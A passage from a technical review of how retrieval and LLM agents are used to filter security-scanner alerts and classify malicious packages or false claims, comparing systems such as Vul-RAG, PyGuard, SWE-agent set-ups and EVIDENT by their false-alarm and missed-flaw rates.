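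Choosing similar items improved results on all three sets by 3 to 13 points. Replacing the lessons with plain past analyses hurt results far more than not choosing similar items. This fits the results for code, where a description of what to check was more useful than another example. The lessons also transferred well. With GPT-4o mini's lessons from Snopes, a fact-checking site, accuracy on PolitiFact was only a point lower than with lessons from PolitiFact itself.

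Using true labels makes false lessons less likely. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues assume that an analysis written to reach the correct label is probably sound. If it isn't, the lesson could teach the system to prefer a persuasive argument with an invented detail. A person should read at least a sample of the lessons before the system uses them.

### Mixed results on malicious packages

In *Detecting Malicious Source Code in PyPI Packages with LLMs*, Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval for detecting malicious packages on PyPI, the Python package index. They expected retrieval to help, but it reached only mediocre accuracy. A Llama-3.1-8B model they fine-tuned on labelled packages reached 97%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the fine-tuned model learned from labels and read descriptions of the code's behaviour. In *Many hands make light work*,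 Zeshan, Di Sipio and colleagues (2026) also report that a multi-agent system reached 99.5% accuracy on this kind of task, beating retrieval-based approaches.

The contents of the stores probably explain the poor result. Ibiyo and colleagues tested three stores separately. One held 6,220 malware-detection rules, which a language model had translated into plain descriptions. Another held 3,474 security advisories about Python packages, none about malware. The third held installation scripts only from malicious packages, so the examples retrieved from it could show the model what an attack looks like but not how harmless code differs.

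Guo, Liu and colleagues built PyGuard, which retrieves examples of both harmless and malicious code. Its store comes largely from code that existing scanners had flagged, including 5,813 false positives. When a sequence of actions in a new package matches a pattern found only in malicious or only in harmless code, PyGuard classifies it immediately. Otherwise, it retrieves the closest harmless and malicious cases. If a stored pattern occurs in both kinds of code, PyGuard adds a rule for telling them apart. One such rule is that encoding system files is suspicious but encoding a user's documents is not.

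PyGuard correctly classified 99.5% of 4,757 held-out packages, about half of them malicious, and raised two false alarms. Existing tools raised between 1,927 and 2,117. Ryan and colleagues estimated that PyPI has 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, PyGuard's precision would be about 94%, or about 82% if its false positive rate were 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

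This shows how well the whole system performs, including on exact matches, which need no retrieved examples. Some of those matches may have been too easy, because attackers often publish the same code in many packages. The 8,543 malicious packages used to build the store contained only 2,283 distinct malicious snippets. If the test packages contained copies of the same snippets, PyGuard could recognise them without having to classify new code. Copies probably don't explain its 98% accuracy on JavaScript packages, though, because the store held only Python code.

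### When the store has nothing useful

*Vul-RAG* includes a rare count of what went wrong in retrieval. Its researchers examined all 40 errors on one group of memory flaws:

| Error | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | No relevant record in the store | 12 |
| Missed flaw | Relevant record too vague | 5 |
| Missed flaw | Relevant record not found | 2 |
| False alarm | Relevant record, but the code used a different valid fix | 11 |
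| False alarm | Irrelevant record | 10 |

A better search could have prevented two of the 19 misses, while twelve required new records. The 21 false alarms need different remedies. Ten came from irrelevant records, often with advice so general that it could apply to almost any function, such as "missing proper validation of specific values". The other eleven came from treating one known fix as the only fix. In those cases the recorded fix was missing, but its absence did not prove that the code was flawed.

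The researchers also assembled 60 functions for which they had checked that the store held relevant knowledge from other flaws. On these, recall was 83% and precision 76%, which implies a false positive rate of about 27%. Recall and the false positive rate were both much better than on the main test, where they were 61% and 40%, although the functions were different.

Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues measured how often the search fails in this way. They counted a search as successful if at least one of its top three records concerned the right type of flaw. *Vul-RAG* succeeded for 66% of functions from its own dataset but only 43% of those from another. LLM4Vuln, another system, succeeded for 12% of functions from that second dataset. A language model had written LLM4Vuln's store from general descriptions of 92 types of flaw, only six of which appeared in LLM4Vuln's own test set.

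Adding records to the store didn't always improve results. *Vul-RAG* judged 20% of pairs correctly with a quarter of its records, 26% with three quarters and 23% with all of them. The drop from 26% to 23% may be noise, but extra records can push a relevant one out of the top three. When a newer model rewrote the records from the same known flaws, the score rose to 36%, so the quality of the descriptions probably mattered more than their number.

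To find the most that better retrieval could achieve, the researchers built a store from the test functions. The top record was now almost always the right one, and it described the exact flaw and its fix. The models still judged only 51% of pairs correctly on average. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 73%, and the weakest reached 13%. No real classifier would have such a store, so a score near 100% after adding retrieval is reason to suspect a leak or an easy test.

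Retrieval can also fail because of the text used for searching. With one system's prompt, the model Phi-4 summarised every function as "Code snippet", so every search was effectively the same. A model can also introduce errors when it converts code into records. Three experts checked the actions that PyGuard's model extracted from 500 pieces of code, and found that 4.8% of the actions did not occur in the code. Once an invented action is in the store, a model can cite it as evidence in a later justification.

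Yang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of fabricated evidence could mislead RoE-FND, but they didn't measure the effect. Their accuracy figures come from tests using the evidence supplied with the datasets, so they may not hold where the people being judged can influence what the system retrieves.

### Making retrieved material safer to use

The first safeguard is control over the store. Only trusted people and processes should be able to add records, and each record should carry its source, its date and the name of whoever confirmed the label. Text from the items under review should never become a trusted record automatically. The system should also log which records each verdict used, so that if a record turns out to be false, the builder can find the affected verdicts and rerun them.

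Balancing the labels of the retrieved examples reduces the bias from one-sided neighbours. PyGuard fetches the closest cases from each class separately, so the model always gets examples of both, even if the store holds far more of one. But equal numbers can lead the model to act as if half of all new items were harmful, when the true base rate may be 1%. The builder should therefore set the alarm threshold using realistic traffic, with retrieval switched on.

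None of the experiments above measures label copying directly, but a builder can measure it on a private test copy. The builder first removes the stated reasons from the retrieved records, since they would contradict the new labels. The builder then swaps the labels on those records, keeps each item and its retrieved code the same, and counts how many verdicts change. If many verdicts follow the swapped labels even though the items contain everything needed to judge them, the model is relying on the labels too much.

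A relevance threshold keeps weak matches out of the prompt. The builder can sort a tuning set by the similarity of the best match and look for the point below which retrieval stops helping. Below that point, the model judges the item without any records. Similarity scores are only a rough guide to relevance, so some systems ask a model to check each record instead. Ibiyo and colleagues did this for the rules and advisories, but a filter can only remove material, so it couldn't supply the missing advisories about malware.

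The last safeguard is letting the classifier abstain. *Vul-RAG* labels a function safe when no record matches, even if the store just doesn't cover the flaw. As a result, it missed the twelve flaws that the store didn't cover. RoE-FND's test on CHEF had a similar problem, because the researchers dropped the dataset's label for claims without enough information. With a "not enough information" label, the classifier could pass such items to a person instead.

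People who check a model's verdicts can also use good records. In a small trial, six programmers judged whether *Vul-RAG*'s verdicts were right. They were correct 60% of the time when they saw only the code and the verdict, and 77% when they also saw the retrieved knowledge. Each condition had only 30 judgments, so the difference is five answers and could easily be due to chance.

A model should also abstain when the retrieved records are relevant but the item is incomplete. In the replication by Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, *Vul-RAG* did worst on flaws in input validation. The checks that prevent those flaws are often spread over several parts of a program, so a model given only one function may retrieve a record describing the right check and still be unable to determine whether the program performs it.

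## Retrieving evidence about the case itself

A model can use a record of past cases to work out which safety check to look for, but it has to examine the program under review to find out whether the check is there. That evidence is often in another file of the same project, where an agent can look for it.

### From a missing fact to a revised verdict

The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the warning and the flagged code, and works out which unknown fact would decide the verdict.
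2. It requests that fact, for example by opening a file or searching the project for a name.
3. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The agent revises its verdict, requests another fact, or answers that it can't tell.

Xiong and Zhang illustrate the loop with an alert from the OWASP Benchmark. The flagged program takes a value that appears to come from a web request, transforms it and adds it to a folder name to make a file path. An attacker who controlled the value could use it to reach files outside the folder, an attack called path traversal. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the alert from a single prompt containing the flagged file, it confidently called the flaw real.

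An agent running the same model opened the helper class that supplies the value and found that the method always returns the word "bar". It then read the code that transforms the value and the settings that select this code, and checked that the folder name is fixed. The path is always the same, so the agent dismissed the warning.

A model could not have learned this fact by reasoning more about the flagged file. The justification is also easy to check because it rests on a specific line in a file. But the helper file marks the method as a safe source, and a model could rely on that remark instead of the code. A tester could check for this by changing the returned value and leaving the remark in place.

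The missing fact may also be in a settings file. Another benchmark program names a weak encryption method as a fallback, and the single prompt produced an alarm about it. The agent found that the project's settings select a stronger method, so the program never uses the fallback.

### Fifty recent alerts

To find out which of the agent's abilities matter, Xiong and Zhang needed alerts that the model couldn't have memorised. They chose five C and C++ projects with flaws that developers fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. They ran CodeQL on the versions from just before the fixes and drew 50 of the 804 alerts at random. Two people labelled 22 of them false and 28 real. A "real" alert is accurate, but an attacker may not be able to exploit what it reports, because some of CodeQL's rules flag problems such as unused code.

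The agent was SWE-agent, which lets a model open files, search a project and run commands. The researchers removed one ability at a time, and also tried several single prompts. These counts follow from their percentages, and the F1 scores treat false alarms as the positive class:

| Set-up | False alarms dismissed, of 22 | Real flaws dismissed, of 28 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 21 | 1 | 95.5% |
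| Agent without access to other files | 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Agent without the multi-turn loop | 9 | 1 | 56.3% |
| Agent without calculations and similar checks | 20 | 3 | 88.9% |
| Agent without settings files | 21 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Single prompt | 8 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Single prompt with different instructions | 17 | 9 | 70.8% |
| Single prompt with automatically chosen related code | 12 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Single prompt with the files the agent had read | 8 | 1 | 51.6% |

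The full agent dismissed 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for the single prompt. Giving the single prompt the files the agent had read did not change its rate. Xiong and Zhang conclude that the agent's advantage comes from gathering evidence and reasoning about it in steps, not merely from having more code to read.

The F1 score makes the loss of file access look worse than it was. Without other files, the agent answered "unknown" on 26 alerts that it had previously judged correctly, but it didn't dismiss any real flaws. A system that passed these alerts to a person would save less work but be no less safe.

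### Whether the loop or the focus helps

The gap between 21 and 8 dismissals among 22 false alarms would be too wide to put down to chance if the alerts were independent, but many of them are closely related. Without the loop, the agent lost 14 correct verdicts, 12 of them on false alarms from one CodeQL rule that reports unused static variables. The version without the loop saw only the lines around each variable's declaration, while the full agent searched further and found where the program used it.

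Each version dismissed nine of the other ten false alarms. So the loop's whole advantage in dismissing false alarms came from one rule, and an ordinary text search could probably have settled most of that rule's cases. This version also had less code to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect.

The single prompt with the agent's files is a better test because it holds the files constant. It failed to dismiss 14 of the 22 false alarms. The full agent had cleared twelve of the 22 by finding a later use of the variable, so at least four of the single prompt's failures were among those twelve. The line showing the later use was probably in the prompt, and the model overlooked it or gave it too little weight. A search shows the model that line directly, whereas the model can miss it in a prompt full of complete files. If that is the explanation, a builder could get much of the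 benefit by running the search beforehand.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When the single prompt used wording from an earlier system, LLM4SA, the model dismissed 17 false alarms instead of 8, but also 9 real flaws instead of 1. The original wording may therefore have made the model reluctant to dismiss anything. Nobody tried the LLM4SA wording together with the agent's files.

The budgets differed too. On the OWASP Benchmark, the same agent averaged nine rounds, about 131,000 tokens and 15 cents per alert. A majority vote over repeated single prompts, with the same files and total budget, would be a fairer baseline. The experiment also used only one model, which is well behind current ones.

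A larger experiment supports the idea that how the evidence reaches the model matters. *VULSOLVER* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a conventional program to find the chain of function calls between a user's input and a dangerous operation. A language model then examined the chain one call at a time. At each step it saw the code of one function, short summaries of the helper functions, and the conclusions so far about whether the input could still be dangerous.

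They tested this on 1,023 programs from the OWASP Benchmark, 492 of them harmless. Every version caught all the real flaws, so the differences are entirely in false alarms. These counts follow from the published precision:

| Version | False alarms, of 492 | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | 4.5% | 96.0% |
| All the code at once | 228 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| No analysis of helper functions | 364 | 74.0% | 59.3% |

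Without the helper functions, the model often couldn't tell that a value had become safe. Giving it all the code at once also produced ten times as many false alarms as going through the code in steps. But a program selected and ordered the material, so the model never chose what to read. The results therefore support using small, focused steps, which don't necessarily require an agent. The results come from short artificial programs and three types of flaw in which an attacker's text reaches a file path, a database query or a system command.

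### Collecting the evidence beforehand

Some systems, such as ZeroFalse by Iranmanesh and colleagues, gather the evidence first and then ask the model once. For each CodeQL alert, a program extracts the route that data takes through the code, the lines between the steps and the signatures of the functions involved. The prompt also contains 10 to 20 rules about the type of flaw and a checklist for the verdict.

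This raised GPT-5's F1 score from 0.621 with a plain prompt to 0.955 on 58 alerts from seven real Java projects. False alarms must be the positive class here, because the reported recall of 0.914 matches 32 of the 35 false alarms, and other models' recall figures also fit a total of 35. GPT-5 dismissed 32 false alarms and none of the 23 real flaws. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, dismissed 33 false alarms but also five real flaws.

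A serious weakness of the test set is that two projects, Keycloak and JSPWiki, supplied 29 of its 35 false alarms and none of its real flaws. A rule that dismissed every alert from those two projects and kept all the others would have an F1 score of 0.906, higher than eight of the ten models. A test needs real and false alerts from the same projects to rule out such shortcuts.

The richer prompt also adds both evidence and instructions, so its effect can't be credited to the evidence alone. It didn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on these alerts fell from 0.615 to 0.372 because the model dismissed only eight false alarms. On the OWASP Benchmark, where even the plain prompt contained the whole test file, the richer prompt raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of three.

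The Tencent study by Du and colleagues uses a larger set of real alerts, 328 false and 105 real. It compares a basic prompt with two ways of adding evidence. LLM4SA supplies the code around the alert, including the functions that call it and the functions it calls. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and has an agent check whether they can. Each cell gives the share of false alarms dismissed, then the share of real bugs kept:

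| Model | Basic prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45%, 66% | 84%, 84% | 98%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26%, 83% | 89%, 72% | 94%, 88% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52%, 62% | 96%, 65% | 98%, 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29%, 84% | 92%, 86% | 95%, 86% |

For three of the four models, LLM4SA dismissed far more false alarms and also kept more real bugs, so those models became better at telling the two apart. A single prompt with plenty of information accounted for most of the improvement, unlike with the 50 C and C++ alerts. The difference may come from the alerts, since most of Tencent's involve only short pieces of code. Du and colleagues also excluded alerts with missing surrounding code, where retrieval would fail. With the discarded records included, more than 90% of the warnings were false, compared with 76% in the test.

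Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and no result in the table meets that target. The only set-ups outside the table that did used Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt to reason step by step and no extra evidence, and they dismissed only about a quarter of the false alarms. Du and colleagues therefore suggest using a filter to replace only one of the two rounds of human review.

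Two human rounds on this dataset take about 127 hours at ten minutes per reading, because a second reviewer rereads the 328 dismissed alerts. If the model did the first round and a person then read every alert once, the work would take about 72 hours, and the person would still see each real bug that the model had dismissed.

Du and colleagues report that the models' explanations cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three, and help even when they contain inaccuracies. They don't report whether reviewers who read the explanations made more mistakes. This matters because a reviewer who spends only three minutes on a warning may accept a persuasive but unsupported explanation.

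### Real flaws lost through filtering

On the OWASP Benchmark, at least one of four scanners raised an alarm on 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best agent, which combined SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut this false positive rate to 6.3%, while a single prompt to the same model cut it to 23.0%.

Xiong and Zhang then ran the agent on the vulnerable programs. It dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22.25%. The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw:

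| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four types account for 289 of the 314 losses. For injection flaws and cross-site scripting, the agent can trace a value and check whether it reaches a dangerous operation. Whether an old hashing method is a vulnerability depends more on security standards and on what the program protects, so retrieving more code won't help if the model applies the wrong standard. In such cases the agent sometimes dismissed the alert as only advice about good practice, or assumed a safeguard that didn't exist.

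These rates also show what the filter would do where flaws are rarer. Suppose 5% of items are vulnerable and the scanners flag all of those. With 77.7% of real flaws kept and a false positive rate of 6.3%, precision is

(0.05 × 0.777) / (0.05 × 0.777 + 0.95 × 0.063) ≈ 39%

Without the agent, precision would be about 5%, so the improvement is large. But in 10,000 items, the agent would keep about 389 real flaws and 599 false alarms, and it would dismiss 111 real flaws. On the benchmark's mix of programs, the same two rates give a precision of 93%.

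Results on real Java projects show the same risk. Xiong and Zhang report that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms among 50 CodeQL alerts. GPT-5 achieved the highest rate while running in OpenHands, an agent system with its own editor and command line. Based on the published percentages, it dismissed 28 of 30 false alarms, but also 12 of 18 real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same system dismissed no real flaws, but it dismissed only 12 of 31 false alarms.

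SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which did best on the OWASP Benchmark, dismissed 64.3% of the false alarms on these projects, only slightly more than the 61.3% that a single prompt dismissed. The sample is small and one researcher labelled nearly all of the alerts, but the results give no reason to expect gains on the benchmark to carry over to projects like these.

### Drifting into other flaws

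Access to more code also gives a model more material to mistake for a vulnerability. On the OWASP Benchmark, DeepSeek Chat had a false positive rate of 11.2% with a single prompt and 13.1% with SWE-agent. Xiong and Zhang found 145 harmless programs that were classified correctly with the single prompt but flagged as vulnerable with the agent.

The agent's reports on these programs were often about something other than the original warning. Ninety-seven discussed error handling, 93 information disclosure and 54 missing cookie protections, and many discussed several of these. In one case, the scanner had warned of cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script in a web page. With a single prompt, the model correctly found that the program neutralises the text before displaying it. The agent raised an alarm because the program showed error details, lacked some cookie settings and left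 an error unhandled.

The net effect was much smaller than 145. The two false positive rates imply that the agent also cleared about 120 harmless programs that the single prompt had flagged. The overall rates don't show that the share of false alarms the agent dismissed rose by 42 points for command injection and fell by 81 points for cookie settings.

Some of the other problems an agent reports may be genuine, and Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that their scoring penalises an agent for finding a different flaw. But the developer asked whether one specific warning was right. A builder can give the agent one field for its verdict on that warning and another for anything else it notices, and use only the first to decide whether the warning was right. The prompt can also require the agent to restate the original claim before it answers. Nobody has measured how much drift these steps would prevent.

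Stronger models can also drift from the issue an alert raises. In the weak-encryption alerts that Claude Sonnet 4 agents wrongly kept, the code also printed error details to the user, and the agents treated this as part of the encryption problem. Access to more sources didn't help either, as OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 41 of 50 false alarms with web browsing and 43 without it.

### Which facts are missing in large projects

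In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that search whole projects for flaws. They sorted 5,896 false alarms from 24 open-source projects and modules by cause. In 63.3% of them, the tool had mistaken a harmless point in the code for a relevant one, for example by treating an ordinary variable as newly reserved memory. In 14.6%, it had failed to follow the data through other functions or files, and in 9.2% it had overlooked a safeguard.

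Fetching more code may fix more than the roughly one false alarm in seven that these shares suggest. The researchers gave each false alarm a single cause and checked for misidentified points first, so an alarm with both of the leading causes counted only as a misidentification. A model may also misjudge a function because it hasn't read the function's definition. The tool IRIS, when run with GPT-4, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 misidentifications, so the overall shares partly reflect that tool's weaknesses. Incomplete tracing across functions caused 36% of CodeQL's false alarms.

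The evidence needed to check a warning may be outside the flagged function. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that a function in the Linux kernel could stop early without releasing memory. The function could do that, but its caller releases the memory whenever the function fails, so the report was a false alarm. To recognize this, the agent needed to look at the caller and follow what happens after a failure.

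One fact about a project can settle thousands of alerts. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings of one type on gpac, a multimedia program, and 4,827 of them came from a single convention. The project's programmers don't check certain functions for an empty result because, used as intended, those functions never return one. A system could retrieve that convention once and apply it to every such alert. But if the convention had an exception, the system would repeat the mistake on every alert the exception covered, so a person should confirm any fact used to judge so many alerts.

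Evidence about the case can also raise recall. When Li, Jiang and colleagues listed each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, CodeQL's recall on known memory leaks rose by 50 percentage points. Recall reached 96% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, raised 44 warnings, nine of them false. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 131, of which 103 were false. Codex made 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code made 21. The researchers take this as a sign that Codex investigated each warning more thoroughly.

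The ratio is weak evidence for that, because reporting fewer warnings automatically raises the number of calls per warning. Codex made fewer calls in total than Claude Code (1,415 against 2,702). Codex also helped to label the warnings, including its own. People checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94% of them, but if Codex made the same error in detecting and in labelling, its warnings would look better than they were.

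### Leaving the dismissal to a program analyser

If an agent dismisses warnings about real flaws, a developer can leave the decision to a conventional program, as EVIDENT does in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. The language model writes a small test program, called a harness, that sets up the conditions in which the suspect code runs. An analyser called Frama-C/Eva then analyses the code for every value the inputs could take. The system dismisses the warning only if the analyser rules out the error.

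One bug in an Android audio driver shows why the model's judgment isn't enough: both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers dismissed the warning about it. The driver uses a number to limit how many items it writes to a 16-item list, and it first rejects any number above 16. But the number can be negative, and a very large negative number passes the check. When the driver stores that number in a smaller format, it can turn into 17, and the driver then writes past the end of the list.

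A model could make the same mistake in the harness by limiting the input to numbers from 0 to 16. The analyser would then correctly find no error in a harness that had excluded the dangerous input. EVIDENT therefore requires numerical inputs to cover every value their type allows. It also checks that the harness reaches the suspect operation and doesn't skip part of the route the scanner reported.

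The paper tests the system on 200 warnings from Android drivers, 160 false and 40 real. BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex both let the model decide. All the results below use GPT-5.5, and the precision figures follow from the counts:

| System | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Precision of remaining alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
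| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| EVIDENT, unchecked, with inputs chosen by the model | 116 | 9 | 41% |
| EVIDENT, with the final decision by the model | 98 | 4 | 37% |

Precision is similar throughout, but recall ranges from 55% to 100%. Someone who looked only at the remaining alerts would hardly notice the difference between a system that had lost no bugs and one that had lost 18. Telling Codex to be careful kept seven more bugs and added one false alarm, so the instruction is worth including, but Codex still lost more than a quarter of the bugs.

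EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of almost 9%, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from one scanner's warnings about two groups of drivers. Its checks target known mistakes in harnesses and can't prove that a harness allows everything the original program does. Each alert costs about 50 cents and takes about ten minutes of computing. The approach needs an error that an analyser can define precisely, such as writing past the end of a list, so it offers little help with a phishing email or a dispute over weak encryption.

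### When to dismiss alerts and when to rank them

Automatic dismissal makes sense when the expected cost of a missed flaw is lower than the cost of a review:

p × C < R

Here p is the chance that a dismissed alert is real, C is the cost of missing a real flaw, and R is the cost of reviewing one alert. The results for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 give values of p for different types of flaw, if 5% of items are vulnerable and the scanners flag all of those:

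| Type of flaw | Chance that a dismissed alert is real | Dismissal pays if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| All types in the benchmark | 1.3% | 79 reviews, or 13 hours |
| Command injection | 0.13% | 770 reviews, or 130 hours |
| Weak hashing | at least 4.3% | 23 reviews, or 4 hours |

The hours are based on ten minutes per review. The weak-hashing figure is based on the favorable assumption that the agent dismissed every false alarm. Even then, a dismissal lowers the chance of a real flaw only from 5% to 4.3%, so those alerts should stay in the queue. For command injection, automatic dismissal could be reasonable in an internal tool, but perhaps not in a payment system, where a single successful attack could cost far more than 130 hours of work.

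A builder should estimate p separately for each type of flaw, using alerts from where the system will run. Showing that a filter loses fewer than 1% of real flaws requires testing it on about 380 of them without losing any. Few organisations have that many of one type, which is a good reason to start by ranking alerts instead of filtering them.

Even for a type with a low loss rate, the system should dismiss an alert only when it can cite a fact that rules the flaw out, such as a helper that always returns the same word. The log should record that the agent opened the file, and the fact must cover every route by which dangerous data could arrive. If a file is missing or the agent answers "unknown", the alert should stay in the queue. Where a suitable analyser exists, it should make the final decision.

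For everything else, the system can rank alerts without removing any. Alerts with a working demonstration of the flaw go first, followed by those with a complete route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, then unknown cases, and finally alerts with a specific reason for dismissal. Each alert should include the retrieved lines so that a reviewer can check the reason without repeating the search.

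Ranking keeps low-ranked flaws from being missed only if somebody reads the bottom of the list. In the 10,000-item example, the agent would put 988 alerts at the top, which would take about 165 hours to review. The roughly 8,850 alerts below them, 111 of them real, would take nearly 1,500 hours. If reviewers always stop before reaching those alerts, ranking has the same effect as dismissing them. Reviewers could estimate how many real flaws are there by spending part of their time on a random sample of the lower alerts, although a sample of 100 would contain only one or two.
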